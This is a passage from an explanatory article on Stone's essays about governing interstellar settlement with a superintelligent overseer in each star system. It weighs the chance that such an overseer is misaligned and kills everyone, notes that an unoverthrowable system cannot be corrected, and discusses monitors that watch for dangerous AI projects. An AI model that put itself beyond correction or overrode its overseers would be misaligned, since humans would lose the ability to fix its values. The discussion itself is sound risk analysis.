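Suffering is on the list because Stone believes that some futures would be worse than extinction, and that people trapped in one might have good reason to end it. Stone admits that a system able to know, see and prevent so much would resemble God, and thinks people might have to build a superintelligence to run it. Each star system would need its own copy, able to act without waiting for instructions, because of the distances between them.

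The proposal relies on people having already learned to build trustworthy AI. Otherwise, every settlement would contain a powerful misaligned AI from its founding, and the oversight system itself could cause all the settlements to fail together.

Whether that gamble is worthwhile depends on how many systems there are and how long they last. Suppose the overseer would prevent 99.9 per cent of releases, but has a 5 per cent chance of being misaligned and killing everyone. With a q of one in a billion, the overseer would cut the risk over a thousand years from 63 per cent to about 5 per cent for a million systems, but raise it from 0.01 per cent to 5 per cent for 100 systems. A small group of settlements would do better to wait until it could build a more reliable overseer.

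Stone acknowledges that the plan sounds authoritarian and hopes that a long period of reflection before departure would solve the problem. The second requirement makes this difficult, because a system that nobody can overthrow can't be corrected either, and a mistake in its original values could last as long as the civilisation. Ćirković makes a similar complaint about any single power that controls the future, and doubts that it could be morally acceptable.

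In the 2026 essay, Stone considers several weaker forms of control. One is to limit how much energy and material a settlement may own. That might prevent a vacuum collapse if causing one took the output of a whole star, but it would not stop self-replicating spacecraft, which could start small. Another is a monitor that looks only for signs of forbidden projects, alerts neighbouring systems and deletes all other data it collects. This would be far less intrusive, although it could miss a dangerous AI that needed little equipment, and neighbours several light-years away might respond too late. A third is to send only machines to other stars, so that no independent societies develop there, but that would also remove the refuges that settlement was supposed to provide.

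Stone would rather postpone interstellar travel until people have solved these problems. Postponement requires enforcement too, and the summary of Deudney's book criticises the book for neglecting how much coercion it would take to keep people on Earth. Crawford doubts that governments and companies will hold back, and would rather strengthen institutions, starting with United Nations oversight under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Moon Agreement of 1979. Kovic (2021) also calls for work on governing space settlement, but notes that there has been almost no progress in recent decades and questions whether a meaningful system can be in place in time.

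If settlers left without an overseer, a faster ship could catch up with them. Stone suggests that its crew could invite the settlers to join the oversight system, but admits that they might refuse. If defence is much easier than attack, nobody could force them. In that case, oversight would have to be part of each settlement from the beginning, although easy defence would make an AI released in one star system less dangerous to the others.

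A reader of Stone's 2025 essay objected that humanity will almost certainly build a superintelligence before it becomes an interstellar civilisation, and that the superintelligence will by then control what people can do. Stone replies that AI might make interstellar ships possible shortly before it becomes superintelligent, so a mission could leave in between. Stone cites a Metaculus forecast with a median date of 2248 for the first interstellar mission carrying people. Most current forecasts for superintelligence are much earlier, which supports the reader's objection. If those forecasts are right, the first superintelligent AI will appear while nearly everyone still lives on Earth, and the number of settled star systems will affect the risk only if humanity survives that AI.
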